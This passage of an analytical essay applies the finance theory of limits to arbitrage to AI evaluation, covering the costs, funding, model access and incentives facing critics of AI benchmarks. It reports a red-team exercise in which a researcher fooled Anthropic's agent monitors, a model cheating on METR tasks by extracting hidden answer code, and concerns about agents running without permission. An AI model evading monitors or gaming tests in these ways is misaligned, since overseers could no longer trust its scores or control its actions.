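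The fee for borrowing shares can change. *Short‐Selling Risk* points out that two shares may be equally cheap to borrow today while one is far more likely to become expensive or unavailable. A short seller who loses access to borrowed shares has to close the position even if the price is still wrong.

Franzoni also summarises a study by Mitchell, Pulvino and Stafford of 82 cases like Palm's between 1985 and 2000. The gap took 236 days to close on average, but in one case it took 2,796 days, and in about 30% of cases it never closed in the expected way, for instance because a company went bankrupt or another firm bought it. Lenders recalled their shares in about 15% of positions. Even with 16 years of data, the returns from betting on these gaps were statistically weak, so traders could be sure that the prices were inconsistent but not that correcting them would be profitable. Mitchell and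 colleagues concluded that this uncertainty discouraged arbitrageurs more than any direct cost.

#### Waiting for other traders

Sometimes no single trader has enough money to correct a price, but several together do. Abreu and Brunnermeier showed in 2002 that this creates a timing problem, which they called synchronisation risk. Traders discover the mispricing at different times, and none knows when the others will act. A trader who moves too early pays to hold the position while the price stays wrong, so each has a reason to wait.

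A year later they went further, arguing that a trader who expects the others to wait may do best to buy the overpriced asset, hold it while the price rises and try to sell before the others do. In that case, the informed traders temporarily make the mispricing worse, even though they all know about it.

#### Fear that the backer will take the idea

In Shleifer and Vishny's model, the backers don't understand the arbitrageur's strategy. One remedy would be a backer who does, such as an investment bank with its own traders. But Kondo and Papanikolaou, in *Financial Relationships and the Limits to Arbitrage*, argue that the arbitrageur has to explain the idea to get the money, and the bank can then use it without paying, because the law doesn't protect trading ideas.

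In their model, a bank that steals an idea loses future business, since later arbitrageurs will hear about it and go elsewhere. That is enough to protect ordinary ideas. But the value of future business depends on how good the average idea is, while the temptation to steal depends on how good this one is. An arbitrageur with unlimited funds would make a profit of

λξ²/8

where ξ is the size of the imbalance that noise traders have created between two assets and λ is how far the price moves for each unit of demand. Doubling the imbalance quadruples the profit, whereas the bank's reputation is worth the same as before. Above some point it pays the bank to steal. Arbitrageurs know this, so they keep their best ideas to themselves and trade on them with too little money.

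More competition between banks gives each bank more reason to steal an arbitrageur's idea, because it expects to earn less from its reputation. A bank also has more reason to steal from a richer arbitrageur, who needs the bank less and leaves it with less to gain from the relationship. These results come from a model, and Kondo and Papanikolaou do not measure how often banks steal ideas. They do show that better-informed backers would not remove every obstacle to correcting a wrong price.

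These costs explain why informed traders leave a wrong price alone, but not how it became wrong. Lamont (2012), in *Go Down Fighting*, says such constraints are necessary for mispricing but not sufficient. They can explain why a sensible trader doesn't sell Palm short, but the mispricing also requires someone willing to pay $95.06 for it.

### What happened to funds under pressure

The history of two hedge funds during the technology bubble closely fits Shleifer and Vishny's account. Franzoni takes it from a 2004 study by Brunnermeier and Nagel, who used the quarterly shareholding reports that large American investors must file. Tiger, which looked for value stocks, refused to chase technology shares and held none by June 1999. Its returns fell behind and its investors pulled out. Soros's fund bought technology shares aggressively and attracted new money. Tiger closed in March 2000, just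 as the bubble burst.

Hedge funds as a group behaved more like Soros. Until the peak, technology shares made up more of their portfolios than of the market, as one would expect from Abreu and Brunnermeier's theory. But the filings leave out short positions, so some funds may also have been betting against the same shares without it appearing in the study's data.

The financial crisis provides broader evidence. Ben-David, Franzoni and Moussawi found that hedge funds cut their American shareholdings by 12% in the worst quarters of 2007 and by 31% in the worst quarters of 2008. Investors' withdrawals and pressure from lenders explained 78% of the selling. Mutual funds, which use far less borrowed money, barely sold. This is good evidence that a shortage of money forced hedge funds to sell, but weaker evidence that prices were wrong, because nobody can say exactly what a bank share was worth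 in the autumn of 2008.

Records of individual trades support the same explanation. *Limits of Arbitrage under the Microscope* (Schmidt, Lunghi and von Beschwitz, 2017) found that the hedge funds in its data tended to close their positions too early and so missed some of the profit. They missed more when they had recently lost money or when markets had become more volatile.

Forced sales can also create a wrong price. Coval and Stafford studied the shares that mutual funds sold most heavily when their investors withdrew large sums. According to Gromb and Vayanos, these shares lost 7.9% over about two quarters, after allowing for the market, and then gained 9.7% over the next 18 months. The slow recovery suggests that few people were ready to buy, although the funds chose which shares to sell and may have picked the ones they trusted least. Later researchers tried to avoid this problem by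 estimating sales from withdrawals alone. Wardlaw showed in 2020 that their measure partly contained the share's own return, and that the price effect nearly disappeared once he removed it.

The economist John Cochrane has asked why pension funds and rich families, who can wait for years, do not buy when hedge funds have to sell. He answers that everyone becomes more cautious in bad times. Haddad and Muir answer that many assets need specialist knowledge and equipment to trade, so outsiders arrive slowly. Their explanation is convincing for complicated contracts such as credit default swaps, which insure against a borrower's failure to pay, but less so for ordinary shares, which anyone with a brokerage account can buy.

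### Two tests with different results

*The Causal Effect of Limits to Arbitrage on Asset Pricing Anomalies* (Chu, Hirshleifer and Ma, 2020) tests what happens when arbitrage becomes easier, which case histories cannot show. It uses an American pilot programme under Regulation SHO that made short selling easier for some shares but not others. The shares were chosen almost at random, so other differences between the two groups are unlikely to explain the result.

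Chu and colleagues looked at *anomalies*, patterns in share prices that seem to offer extra profit without extra risk. For each anomaly, they built a portfolio that bought the shares that looked underpriced and sold short those that looked overpriced. The portfolio's return is a rough measure of how much mispricing remains. During the pilot, the monthly return fell by 0.72 percentage points for shares in the programme, or about 8.6 points a year. The whole effect came from the overpriced shares, the ones a change in short-selling rules should affect.

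This is the best evidence that a limit to arbitrage keeps prices wrong, because it comes close to a controlled experiment. But the pilot tested only one limit. It did not make backers more patient or protect traders' ideas, so it cannot show how much those things matter.

Brav, Heaton and Li (2010), in *The Limits of the Limits of Arbitrage*, tested whether risk deters arbitrageurs from correcting prices. Arbitrageurs who specialise in a few shares can't spread their risk widely, so Shleifer and Vishny had predicted that they would avoid shares whose prices move a lot for reasons other than the general market, leaving those shares more mispriced. Brav and colleagues compared the strength of pricing anomalies in shares with low and high volatility of this kind. The prediction held up well for overpriced shares, but they found no support for it in underpriced shares, including value stocks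 and companies with surprisingly good earnings.

This is awkward for Shleifer and Vishny, whose model is about an underpriced asset and whose main example is value stocks. One defence is that volatility is only a stand-in for the risk a fund manager faces, and that the manager's backers may react to things volatility doesn't capture. But the two tests are quite consistent with each other without that defence, because both find strong effects where a trader has to sell short but not where a trader only has to buy. The evidence that practical obstacles to short selling keep prices too high is therefore considerably stronger than the evidence that nervous backers keep them too low.

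### Small traders who published what they knew

Traders with little money can sometimes bring down an overpriced share price, which suggests that the difficulty of short selling may not be the main obstacle to correcting it. Ljungqvist and Qian (2016), in *How Constraining Are Limits to Arbitrage?*, studied 124 campaigns in the United States between 2006 and 2011 in which a small trader sold a company's shares short and then published a free report on why they were overpriced. The targets' shares lost $14.8 billion in value altogether.

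An earlier version of the paper, Ljungqvist and Qian (2014), covers 113 target companies and gives more detail. The 17 traders were individuals or small firms, most of which did not manage outside money. Their investigations could take months. They recorded telephone calls with managers, compared what Chinese companies had told regulators in China and in America, and hid cameras near factories to see how much they shipped. One trader sent investigators to 60 shops in ten cities to find out whether a company's kitchen appliances were selling. Another reported that company guards had detained and beaten local staff.

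On the day a first report came out, the target's share price fell by an average of 8.2%, after allowing for other influences on returns. After three months it was down 21.9%, and after a year 56.8%.

The traders' own selling was far too small to cause this. On the day before a report, new short positions in the target averaged about $4.6 million, or 0.48% of its shares. Other short sellers did not join them afterwards, because the fee for borrowing the shares jumped by 52% on the day of the report and kept rising. The main change was in trading by existing shareholders, which rose to about five times its normal level. In 2014 Ljungqvist and Qian could not tell directly whether these shareholders were selling to newcomers or to each other, but the published version of their paper reports that they were selling.

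Shareholders already owned the overpriced asset, so they could sell it without borrowing shares or relying on patient backers. They also stood to lose money if they ignored a convincing report, which is rarely true of people who read a critique of an AI benchmark.

But a report had to be convincing to move the share price. The price fell by 12.5% on the day if the trader's earlier claims had proved correct. If the trader had a poor record, it fell by only 4.5%, which might have been chance. New facts mattered even more, as reports that contained them moved the price by 10.2%, while those that only reinterpreted public figures moved it by 1.7%, too little to distinguish from zero.

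Investors were mostly right to believe the evidence. Regulators, prosecutors or stock exchanges later disproved only 19% of the reports that made serious new allegations. Exchanges delisted 35% of the target companies, and 23% of the targets corrected their published earnings.

Ljungqvist and Qian conclude that the limits to arbitrage may be less constraining than economists had assumed. Their evidence supports this only for companies that someone could afford to investigate, because overpriced companies that were too expensive to investigate never entered the sample. By publishing what they found, traders got around their shortage of capital and the wait for other traders to act, but someone still had to pay for the investigation. A short position would have earned an estimated 18.2% over three months after borrowing fees, so a trader with $1 million at stake would have made about $182,000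 before paying for investigators, cameras and possibly lawyers.

Larger funds publish as well, so publication alone does not prove that a trader lacked the money to act quietly. In 2015 the hedge fund Lakewood Capital told an investment conference that Universal Insurance Holdings lacked sufficient reserves, and the insurer's shares fell by nearly 30% the next day. *Short Campaigns by Hedge Funds* (2026) uses this example to argue that such funds probably don't publish mainly because they are short of money, since they often have plenty. An earlier version of the study, *Active Short Selling by Hedge Funds*, found that the targets of such campaigns lost about 7% on average after allowing for other influences on returns.

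In Europe, small and large funds seem to divide the work. *See it, Say it, Shorted* (Chen, 2023) used daily records of short positions to show that the funds that publish reports on their targets are typically small and young. They sell short, release a report and take their profit soon afterwards. Larger funds start selling when the report appears and keep adding to their positions even after the publisher has left. A public report can solve Abreu and Brunnermeier's timing problem because it gives everyone the same moment to act. Ljungqvist and Qian saw no such later selling by larger funds in America, perhaps because the targeted companies' shares were so hard to borrow.

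## The view that critics cannot afford to correct the flaws

Suppose a doctoral student suspects that a popular test of AI agents gives unreliable scores. To prove it, she has to run the test many times on several models, which may cost more than her research budget. The developer won't give her access to the model version its own staff use. By the time she publishes, the company has released a new model, and readers wonder why they should care about the old one. Her funders see a year's work that changed nothing and give the next grant to somebody else.

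In this invented example, the flaw survives although nobody is dishonest or stupid. Shleifer and Vishny's theory is attractive for AI because it can explain why a weakness persists even when capable people see it and want it gone. But each part of the example needs evidence, and since Shleifer and Vishny wrote about traders, the AI counterparts of the limits they described are inferences.

### What a proof costs

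If a lack of money were the main obstacle to correcting flaws, those that are expensive to prove would last longer than those that are cheap to prove, and more flaws would disappear once critics had more money.

The cost of testing varies widely. *Our Experience Running Independent Evaluations on LLMs* reports spending about $2,040 on a mathematics benchmark, including $1,750 on prizes for a hackathon that produced the questions. Tests of agents cost far more, because the model works through many steps on each task. Hugging Face's *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026) reports that the organisers of the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, a public ranking, spent about $40,000 to run nine models on nine benchmarks once. It puts the cost of one run of PaperBench, in which a model tries to reproduce 20 machine-learning papers, at about $9,500. Comparing six models on PaperBench, with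 three runs each, costs more than $150,000.

A single run is also weak evidence, because an agent may behave differently each time. On τ-bench, a test of customer-service agents, performance can drop from 60% on one run to 25% when the agent must succeed on all eight. Repeating the whole leaderboard eight times would cost about $320,000, so a critic who wants to show that single-run scores are misleading may have to pay eight times what the original scores cost.

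The developer could pay for an evaluation far more easily than outside critics can. Hugging Face puts the cost of training a frontier model at $50 million to $100 million, so even the $320,000 evaluation would add less than 1%. Money now limits academics, government institutes and journalists more than technical skill does.

Shortening older benchmarks, which ask fixed questions and don't require the model to act, can save money. Researchers have cut one general-knowledge test from 14,000 questions to 100 with an error of about 2%. Agent benchmarks can shrink by a factor of only 2 to 3.5 before the ranking of models changes. But a short test that reproduces the ranking of a long one also reproduces any flaws in that ranking, so these savings help people who want to rank models more than people who want to check whether the ranking is valid.

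Some flaws in expensive tests are cheap to prove. According to Hugging Face, an agent that does nothing passed 38% of the airline tasks in the original version of τ-bench. Anyone could afford that experiment, and its result is more damaging than most statistical criticism.

The cost of proof also doesn't explain well which flaws have lasted. It is a good explanation for the lack of evidence about how reliable agents are. But FutureHouse needed only 321 questions to expose the wrong answers in Humanity's Last Exam, and a corrected version still took fourteen months. Stein-Perlman only had to read companies' safety reports to show that they did not explain their conclusions.

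### Who pays outside evaluators

METR's funding has grown quickly. According to METR's *New Support Through The Audacious Project* (2024), donors gave about $38 million to a joint project with the research organisation RAND, including about $17 million for METR. METR's *November 2025 progress report* (2025) told donors that each of its three main lines of work could use about $5 million in 2026. In August 2026 METR announced that it had raised commitments of around $71 million in six months, almost five times the $15 million it had asked for and roughly what Hugging Face thinks it costs to train one frontier model.

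Other organisations have also raised millions of dollars. Epoch AI's *Funders* lists $8.5 million in April 2025 and $22.7 million in October 2026 from Coefficient Giving, a philanthropic funder, as well as $600,000 for computing. AVERI, an institute that a former OpenAI policy researcher founded to promote independent audits, raised $7.5 million, according to The Decoder's *Former OpenAI policy chief launches institute for independent AI safety audits*.

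This is strong evidence that the best-known outside evaluators are no longer short of money. It is much weaker evidence about the doctoral student's funding, because most of the money went to organisations with a reputation. Shleifer and Vishny predicted the same division between established and new funds.

Even a well-funded evaluator may struggle to hire. Before the August announcement, METR's founder, Elizabeth Barnes, wrote in *elizabethbarnes's quick takes* that METR's main constraint was finding excellent researchers and engineers. Money was part of the problem, because METR competes for staff with AI companies, whose pay was rising fast. flyingpenguin's *METR DFIR Role*, a blog post hostile to METR, reports that METR advertised a computer forensics job at $402,048 to $578,583 a year. Even the lower salary exceeds the cost of running the agent leaderboard eight times. The new money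 seems to be helping, since METR's *Progress Report* (2026) credits donors' support for several good hires that spring.

METR gets its money from individuals, foundations, the UK's AI Security Institute and a small contract from the European AI Office. It has accepted no funding from AI companies, but it uses a significant amount of free access to their models. According to flyingpenguin, OpenAI donated roughly $400,000 in credits for one investigation into an incident involving an OpenAI model. An evaluator in this position has enough computing only as long as the company it evaluates keeps donating it.

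METR has also become stricter about donors while its income has grown. Barnes's appeal welcomed donations from individual employees of AI companies, subject to limits. METR now refuses all donations from employees of frontier companies, a rule that an organisation desperate for funds would have found hard to adopt. AVERI has accepted money from such employees.

### Getting access to the model

An outside evaluator can't test an unreleased model unless the developer supplies it, just as a short seller can't act without borrowing a share. If lack of access were an important limit, evaluators who got more access would soon prove things that evaluators without it could not.

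Early evaluators had very little access to the models they tested. METR began as a team at the Alignment Research Center, which tested versions of GPT-4 before OpenAI released it. The team could not fine-tune the model (train it further for particular tasks) and never received the final version. OpenAI acknowledged in its system card that the final version had improvements relevant to the team's results, and that a reliable judgement would require testing that version.

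METR later objected when people called this work an audit. *Clarifying METR's auditing role* states that nobody should consider METR to have audited GPT-4 or Claude. METR did the work under a non-disclosure agreement, had no right to tell outsiders what it found, and had no formal agreement that its findings would affect the decision to release. A reader who saw METR's name in a system card could easily have assumed that it had audited the model.

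The terms had improved by June 2026, when METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI gave METR the final version, a "railfree" version and the model's raw chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before answering. OpenAI still had to approve METR's account and could legally have blocked conclusions that relied on non-public information. METR changed none of its conclusions after OpenAI's review, but it warned readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

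It is harder to find out how much time evaluators get. METR's account describes what OpenAI provided but not how many days METR had to use it. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had slashed the time it spent on safety testing. Stein-Perlman thought this fitted earlier signs that the company rushed its dangerous-capability tests and ran them on weaker, unfinished versions of its models. But he doubted that longer testing before every release was the right thing to demand. He thought a company could run slow tests after finishing a model if it left a margin for error and used stricter filters in the first weeks.

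The best evidence that access matters comes from two exercises inside companies. In one, a METR researcher played the part of a misbehaving model and spent three weeks attacking the software that Anthropic uses to monitor its own AI agents for severe misbehaviour. The researcher disabled or fooled the monitors with modest effort. The monitors would have detected the plan almost immediately if they had also had access to the researcher's notes, so current models would find the same trick very hard. In October 2026 METR described a similar three-week exercise at OpenAI by one METR employee and one from Redwood Research, another safety organisation. Both exercises found new vulnerabilities.

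At the salaries in METR's advertisement, three weeks of one specialist's time costs roughly $23,000 to $33,000. Many organisations could pay that, but they could not have done the experiment without permission to work inside the company.

However, these flaws were newly discovered. Lack of access can explain why a known flaw persists only if proving the flaw still requires evidence that the developer alone can supply. Critics may need such evidence to show how much evaluation awareness changes a model's behaviour, but not to show that a report anyone can read is badly explained.

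### Whether funders punish early warnings

A critic's funders, like the backers in Shleifer and Vishny's model, can't easily tell bad luck from bad judgement. Someone who correctly warns that a test would miss a dangerous model may wait years before such a model exists, and until then they look much like someone who is wrong. If funders behaved like those backers, they would drop critics whose warnings had not yet come true, and critics would learn to choose problems that produce results quickly.

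The closure of AI Lab Watch, Stein-Perlman's website on companies' safety practices, isn't evidence that funders abandon critics. He stopped maintaining it in September 2025, three months after publishing his complaint about the companies' dangerous-capability reports. A later profile says that he is researching donation opportunities, but not why he moved. When he launched the site, he wrote in *Introducing AI Lab Watch* that a version designed to attract more attention would be "effortful and costly", and that he expected somebody else to fill that gap soon. This explains why he kept the project modest, but not why he ended it, and it concerns his own time rather than a funder's willingness to keep supporting him.

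The large grants of 2026 may be consistent with the theory, though they seem to contradict it. In May METR published its Frontier Risk Report, which concluded that AI agents inside the companies plausibly had the means and motive to start running without permission on a small scale. Donors may have decided that METR's long-standing worries were coming true and rewarded it for being right. That would fit Shleifer and Vishny's model, in which backers respond to gains as well as losses.

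Patient funders and performance-driven funders behave alike when the news favours the critic, so telling them apart requires watching what they do in a year with little news. Published lists of grants are little help because they leave out failed applications. A funder might also refuse a critic for reasons unrelated to performance, such as wanting to stay on good terms with a company. That would silence the critic just as effectively, but it would not be the mechanism Shleifer and Vishny described.

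### When a doubtful measure becomes popular

For a critic, the equivalent of noise-trader risk would be to lose standing while the measure under criticism gains prestige.

METR's "time horizon" shows how a measure can become more popular than its evidence warrants. METR times skilled people on a set of software tasks, then estimates the task length, in human working time, at which a model succeeds half the time. Nine months after METR introduced the measure, one of its main authors complained in a METR post (2026) that many people overstated its precision and drew conclusions that the evidence did not fully support. Some readers mistook it for the length of time a model can work on its own.

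The measure can be very imprecise. The estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol, for example, depends almost entirely on how METR counts cheating attempts. METR caught this model cheating more often than any other public model it had tested with the same software. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

| How METR counts cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
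|---|---|---|
| As failure, its standard method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Not at all, discarding those attempts | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | Over 270 hours | None given |

METR did not consider any of these figures a robust measurement. It instead used other benchmark scores from OpenAI and the long-term trend to judge that the model was not far ahead of its rivals.

Being open about the weaknesses of its best-known measure, the time horizon, seems to have done METR no harm. A leading critic of the measure helped create it, and METR prospered as it became famous. The New York Times profiled METR in April 2026, and the $71 million followed in August. If noise-trader risk mattered here, the measure's critics should have suffered during this period.

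An outsider might have had a harder time. Time horizons rose about sixfold in the nine months before the author's post, so anyone who had called the estimates imprecise at the start could have looked foolish by the end, even though an imprecise measure can still show a real increase. There seems to be no record of a critic losing a job or a grant this way.

Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR has too few staff, is too close to Anthropic and has no authority that Anthropic cannot revoke. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to people at AI companies. Gyges's complaint suggests that an evaluator can lose standing by cooperating with a developer. Under noise-trader risk, it would instead suffer for opposing a popular view.

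A critic can publish, wait and work on something else, unlike a trader whose position is losing money, who may have to find cash the same day or close it. A benchmark's growing popularity does serious harm only to someone who has staked a career or an organisation on its failure.

### Slow criticism and fast releases

A critic of AI practice would face a horizon mismatch like a fund manager's if the next model made the critic's work look out of date before it was finished. Some dates in METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports can help measure this problem.

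| Anthropic's document | Date | METR's review | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sabotage risk report, Claude Opus 4.6 | 11 February 2026 | 12 March | 29 days |
| Risk report, section on automated research | February 2026 | 8 May | 69 to 96 days |
| Risk report, section on misalignment | August 2026 | 20 October | 50 to 80 days |
| Risk report, section on automated research | August 2026 | 5 November | 66 to 96 days |

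The ranges allow for any publication date within the month. For comparison, Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5 is dated 24 July 2026, and METR published its evaluation of the next version, Opus 5.5, 60 days later. A review that takes 29 days would be finished within such an interval, but one that takes more than 66 days would not.

This comparison is rough, because it combines different models and the periodic risk reports cover all of Anthropic's models at once. It probably makes independent criticism look faster than it usually is, since METR had Anthropic's cooperation and an unredacted copy of the sabotage report. A critic without either has to start from what the company publishes.

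Testing a model before its release avoids most of the delay, and METR did this for GPT-5.6 Sol and Opus 5.5. But METR has not always kept up with new releases. When it published *Claude Opus 4.5 achieves 50%-time horizon of around 4 hrs 49 mins* in December 2025, it was still evaluating other recent models.

A developer can also respond quickly, and in at least one case the review and revision took only weeks. By 3 March, 20 days after the date of the original sabotage report, Anthropic had given METR a revised version. METR (2026) expected the content of the public report to be changed to match.

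A critic could save money by waiting to run a test. Cottier (2025), in *Rising Cost of Evaluations, Falling Cost of Intelligence*, notes that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls by a factor of 9 to 900 each year. A result that costs $90,000 today would cost between $100 and $10,000 a year from now. By then, however, many people could use the ability that the test was supposed to warn about. Waiting would also not save money for a critic who wants to test the newest models. *The Price of Progress* found that the cost of running benchmarks has stayed flat or risen, because newer models use more computing to reach their higher scores.

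Delay harms a critic less than a trader. A fund that has to sell early permanently loses the later profit, but a published criticism can still be useful because developers usually reuse tests on later models. For example, a review of how Anthropic tested Opus 5 would come too late to affect that model's release, but could still improve the testing of Opus 5.5 and its successors.

Evidence from older models does become less persuasive. Yu and colleagues used Claude 3 Haiku to show that refusal rates can be misleading, and a developer could reply that its current models behave differently. The critic would then have to repeat the work on a newer model, perhaps at a higher price, even though the original point was correct.

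### Being the first to drop a benchmark

Abreu and Brunnermeier's traders hesitate because none of them can correct the price alone. People who use a flawed benchmark can be in the same position. A developer that stops reporting a score its rivals still report may seem to be hiding a bad result. An evaluator that switches to a better test can no longer compare new models with old ones. If everyone switched on the same day, dropping the old score would no longer look suspicious, and nobody would be disadvantaged by going first.

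If this view is right, we would expect people to keep using a benchmark after admitting that it is flawed. Scale Labs does something close to this by ranking new models on the original version of Humanity's Last Exam, although a cleaned-up version exists. Switching would mean retesting older models or restarting the ranking. Similarly, METR kept publishing time-horizon figures for GPT-5.6 Sol after deciding that none was robust, though it explained why at length.

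Neither case proves that anyone is waiting for anyone else. Scale Labs may believe the old version is good enough for ranking, and METR may think an uncertain number with a warning is better than no number.

The Holistic Agent Leaderboard began correcting its flaws without waiting for others to do the same. Its organisers removed one agent setup from the rankings in December 2025, after discovering a data leak through their own logs. They later stopped evaluating new models to work on making the results more reliable. They needed nobody's permission, but a leaderboard without the latest models is less useful to visitors, who may switch to a more current but less careful one.

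A developer probably has more to lose than a research group from dropping a flawed benchmark, because its scores help sell a product. Measuring the loss would require a case in which one company dropped a respected benchmark well before its rivals, and evidence of how customers and journalists reacted. A published criticism could lead a benchmark's users to drop it at the same time, as a short seller's report can lead investors to sell together, but only if each user believed that the others would act on it.

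### Where the comparison with finance holds

Of the limits on critics, restricted access to models most closely matches a limit that short sellers face. An evaluator borrows a model much as a short seller borrows a share, and the lender can ask for it back. The evidence from finance is strongest for this kind of limit. But a share's lender usually has no particular interest in defending the company's reputation, while a developer is lending its model to someone who may criticise it. When a developer refuses access, it is hard to separate the evaluator's practical difficulty from the developer's self-interest.

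Computing costs are a good explanation for why flaws persist in agent tests that need many repetitions, if the critic works outside the few organisations that now have large budgets. They don't explain well why mistakes persist when one person can demonstrate them with a few hundred questions or a careful reading.

The comparison between critics and arbitrageurs is weakest on the central claim of Shleifer and Vishny's theory, that arbitrageurs become less able to correct an error as it grows. METR's funding grew while its best-known measure was becoming less reliable, which is closer to the reverse. Horizon mismatch is a real problem for a critic who hopes to influence a particular release, but it is much less serious for one who wants to change how a company tests its models.

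A trader also moves the price just by buying, whereas a critic can only buy proof, which other people then have to accept and act on. Stein-Perlman thought safety at Google DeepMind and Anthropic depended less on having good plans than on leaders' willingness to make moderate sacrifices. If he was right, critics with more money would document many more flaws well but not get many more corrected.

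The biggest gap in the evidence concerns critics who gave up, because those who run out of money before proving anything publish nothing. The view that critics can't afford to correct flaws could therefore be more accurate than the public record suggests, especially for students and small teams. Funders could help settle this by publishing anonymized records of the projects they turned down, and evaluators could help by stating how many days they had with each model. METR's $71 million will provide another test, because if a lack of money was the obstacle, the known flaws METR now chooses to work on should disappear faster than similar ones that nobody has the funds to pursue.

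## The view that nobody is paid to correct them

Even a trader with unlimited money buys an underpriced share only because they expect its price to rise. The short sellers in Ljungqvist and Qian's study paid for their investigations because they expected to profit when prices fell. Someone who shows that a safety test is unsound can't profit this way, because no market sets a price on a test's credibility. There is also no date, like the last period in Shleifer and Vishny's model, when the people who were right collect their money.

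This suggests a simpler explanation than limits to arbitrage, the finance theory in which a profit exists but traders have trouble reaching it. A critic of an AI test may earn almost nothing even after succeeding completely. If so, small budgets and short deadlines matter much less, and making criticism easier may change little.

A critic could sell short the shares of a listed AI company before publishing, but a flaw in one test would rarely change what investors think the whole company is worth.

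### Errors that nobody can profit from

In 2017 Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long written about the dangers of AI, distinguished between efficient, inexploitable and adequate systems. A market is *efficient*, relative to you, if you can't predict which way its prices will move on average. It is *inexploitable* if you can't profit from its mistakes, even those you can predict. In one of Yudkowsky's examples, an investor who thinks a town's houses are too expensive can refuse to buy one but can't sell a particular house short, so the optimists set the price. Start-ups are similar. When the photo-sharing company Color Labs raised $41 million, many people on a technology forum predicted that it would fail. It did, and its team went to Apple for $7 million, but the forum's users had no way to bet against it.

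*Adequacy* is about results. A system is adequate at saving lives, for example, if people have already taken the cheap and obvious opportunities to save them. Yudkowsky argues that a system can be inexploitable and still very inadequate, because everyone in it works on what they are rewarded for, and nobody is rewarded for fixing the neglected problem.

He attributes inadequacy to three causes. Sometimes the people who make a decision don't benefit from making it well. Sometimes a person who knows better can't convince the people in charge, because they hear equally urgent appeals from many others who are wrong. Sometimes a group is stuck in a bad equilibrium, an arrangement that most members would leave together but that penalises anyone who leaves alone.

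Each of these could plausibly happen in AI testing, although this is an inference. A reviewer who accepts a paper on a badly defined benchmark doesn't suffer when a government later relies on the scores. An official who receives complaints about ten benchmarks may be unable to tell which complaint is serious. A developer may hesitate to drop a popular benchmark before its rivals do. Only the reviewer's case is strictly about rewards. Paying critics more would not directly give the official a reason to trust them, or get the developer's rivals to drop the benchmark at the same time.

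Inadequacy can also end. American hospitals long neglected a five-item checklist that included hand-washing and could at least halve the infections caused by tubes in patients' large veins. Yudkowsky found that by 2015 hospitals were adopting such precautions more widely and these infections had fallen by 43%. His theory can explain why a known remedy goes unused, but it doesn't predict how long the neglect will last.

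### What a fix is worth to the critic

A hypothetical example shows how much the critic's share of the benefit matters. Suppose that fixing a flawed safety test is worth $10 million to the public, and the critic would receive 0.1% of that in money or equivalent career benefits. Trying to fix it costs the critic $40,000 and has a 30% chance of success.

expected reward = value of the fix × critic's share × chance of success

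expected reward = $10,000,000 × 0.001 × 0.3 = $3,000

The critic can expect to lose $37,000, so one who cares only about personal gain won't try, even though the public's expected benefit is $3 million, 75 times the $40,000 cost. Halving the cost would still leave the critic with an expected loss of $17,000. Even if success were certain, the critic would receive only $10,000. At the original cost, the critic would need more than 1.33% of the public benefit to expect a profit.

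But cost sometimes matters. If the critic kept 1% instead of 0.1%, the expected reward would be $30,000, and halving the cost would make a losing project profitable. Cheaper proof therefore helps critics who are already close to breaking even. Nobody seems to have measured how many critics are in that position, so it is hard to choose between this explanation and the one based on cost.

A short seller can earn more by betting more on the same fall in price, but a critic who is very sure of a flaw can't claim a larger share of the benefit unless somebody offers a bounty. A charitable funder can solve this by counting the public's $3 million as its own gain and paying the $40,000. METR's donors appear to do something like this, so "nobody is paid" is too strong a description of the whole field.

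The funder's motives matter as much as the critic's. In Yudkowsky's imaginary example, a research project needs both a researcher and a funder. Even a single researcher who wants to do as much good as possible can take on the most neglected project, despite the few citations it brings, as long as funders share that goal. If funders mainly want prestige, the researcher can't get the money, so the project doesn't get done.

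### A model of colleagues who check each other

In the example, the flaw already exists, but people may write better tests if they expect someone to check them. *Above a Swamp* (Kiri, Lacetera and Zirulia, 2015) models this effect in science, where checking a colleague's work takes time that a researcher could spend on new findings.

In their model, an author decides whether to work carefully at an extra cost *d*. Careful work is always sound, while careless work is sound with probability *q*. A colleague, who can't see how careful the author was, decides whether to check the paper at a cost *c*. The colleague earns *B* for exposing a flawed paper and nothing for confirming a sound one. Publication is worth *V* to the author, who loses all of it if the colleague exposes a flaw.

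Even if every author is careless, a check has an expected reward of only (1 − *q*) × *B*. If it costs more than that, nobody checks and authors have no reason to take care. If it costs less, neither side can settle on one course. Colleagues would stop checking if authors were always careful, and authors would then become careless. The equilibrium is a mixture, in which

share of papers that are sound = 1 − *c*/*B*

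share of papers that colleagues check = *d* / ((1 − *q*) × *V*)

The table uses invented values: *q* = 0.5, *B* = 10, *d* = 4 and *V* = 40.

| Cost of a check | Authors who take care | Sound papers | Papers checked | Papers exposed as flawed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0% | 50% | 0% | 0% |
| 6 | 0% | 50% | 0% | 0% |
| 4 | 20% | 60% | 20% | 8% |
| 2 | 60% | 80% | 20% | 4% |
| 1 | 80% | 90% | 20% | 2% |

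Lowering the cost from 8 to 6 achieves nothing, as in the safety test example. Below 5, each reduction improves quality, but colleagues still check only a fifth of papers. Quality improves because authors take more care, knowing that a colleague would find checking worthwhile if they didn't. Colleagues then expose fewer flaws because there are fewer to find. Kiri et al. point out that when nobody in a field exposes flaws, the reason may be that nobody is looking for them.

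If AI testing works in the same way, making checking easier should improve future benchmarks more than existing ones. But the model assumes that an author loses the whole value of a publication as soon as a flaw is exposed. The makers of an AI benchmark can keep their citations, and companies can keep quoting the scores, long after someone has proved a flaw. The threat of exposure, which makes authors careful in the model, is then much weaker.

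Lowering the cost of checking may also lead some authors to abandon worthwhile projects because they expect close scrutiny, so a field could end up with sounder benchmarks but fewer of them. More potential checkers don't necessarily help either, because they have to share the credit. With two colleagues instead of one and a checking cost of 4, each checks less often and the share of sound papers falls from 60% to about 58%. But in a very small field, researchers who expect to meet again may tacitly agree not to check each other's work.

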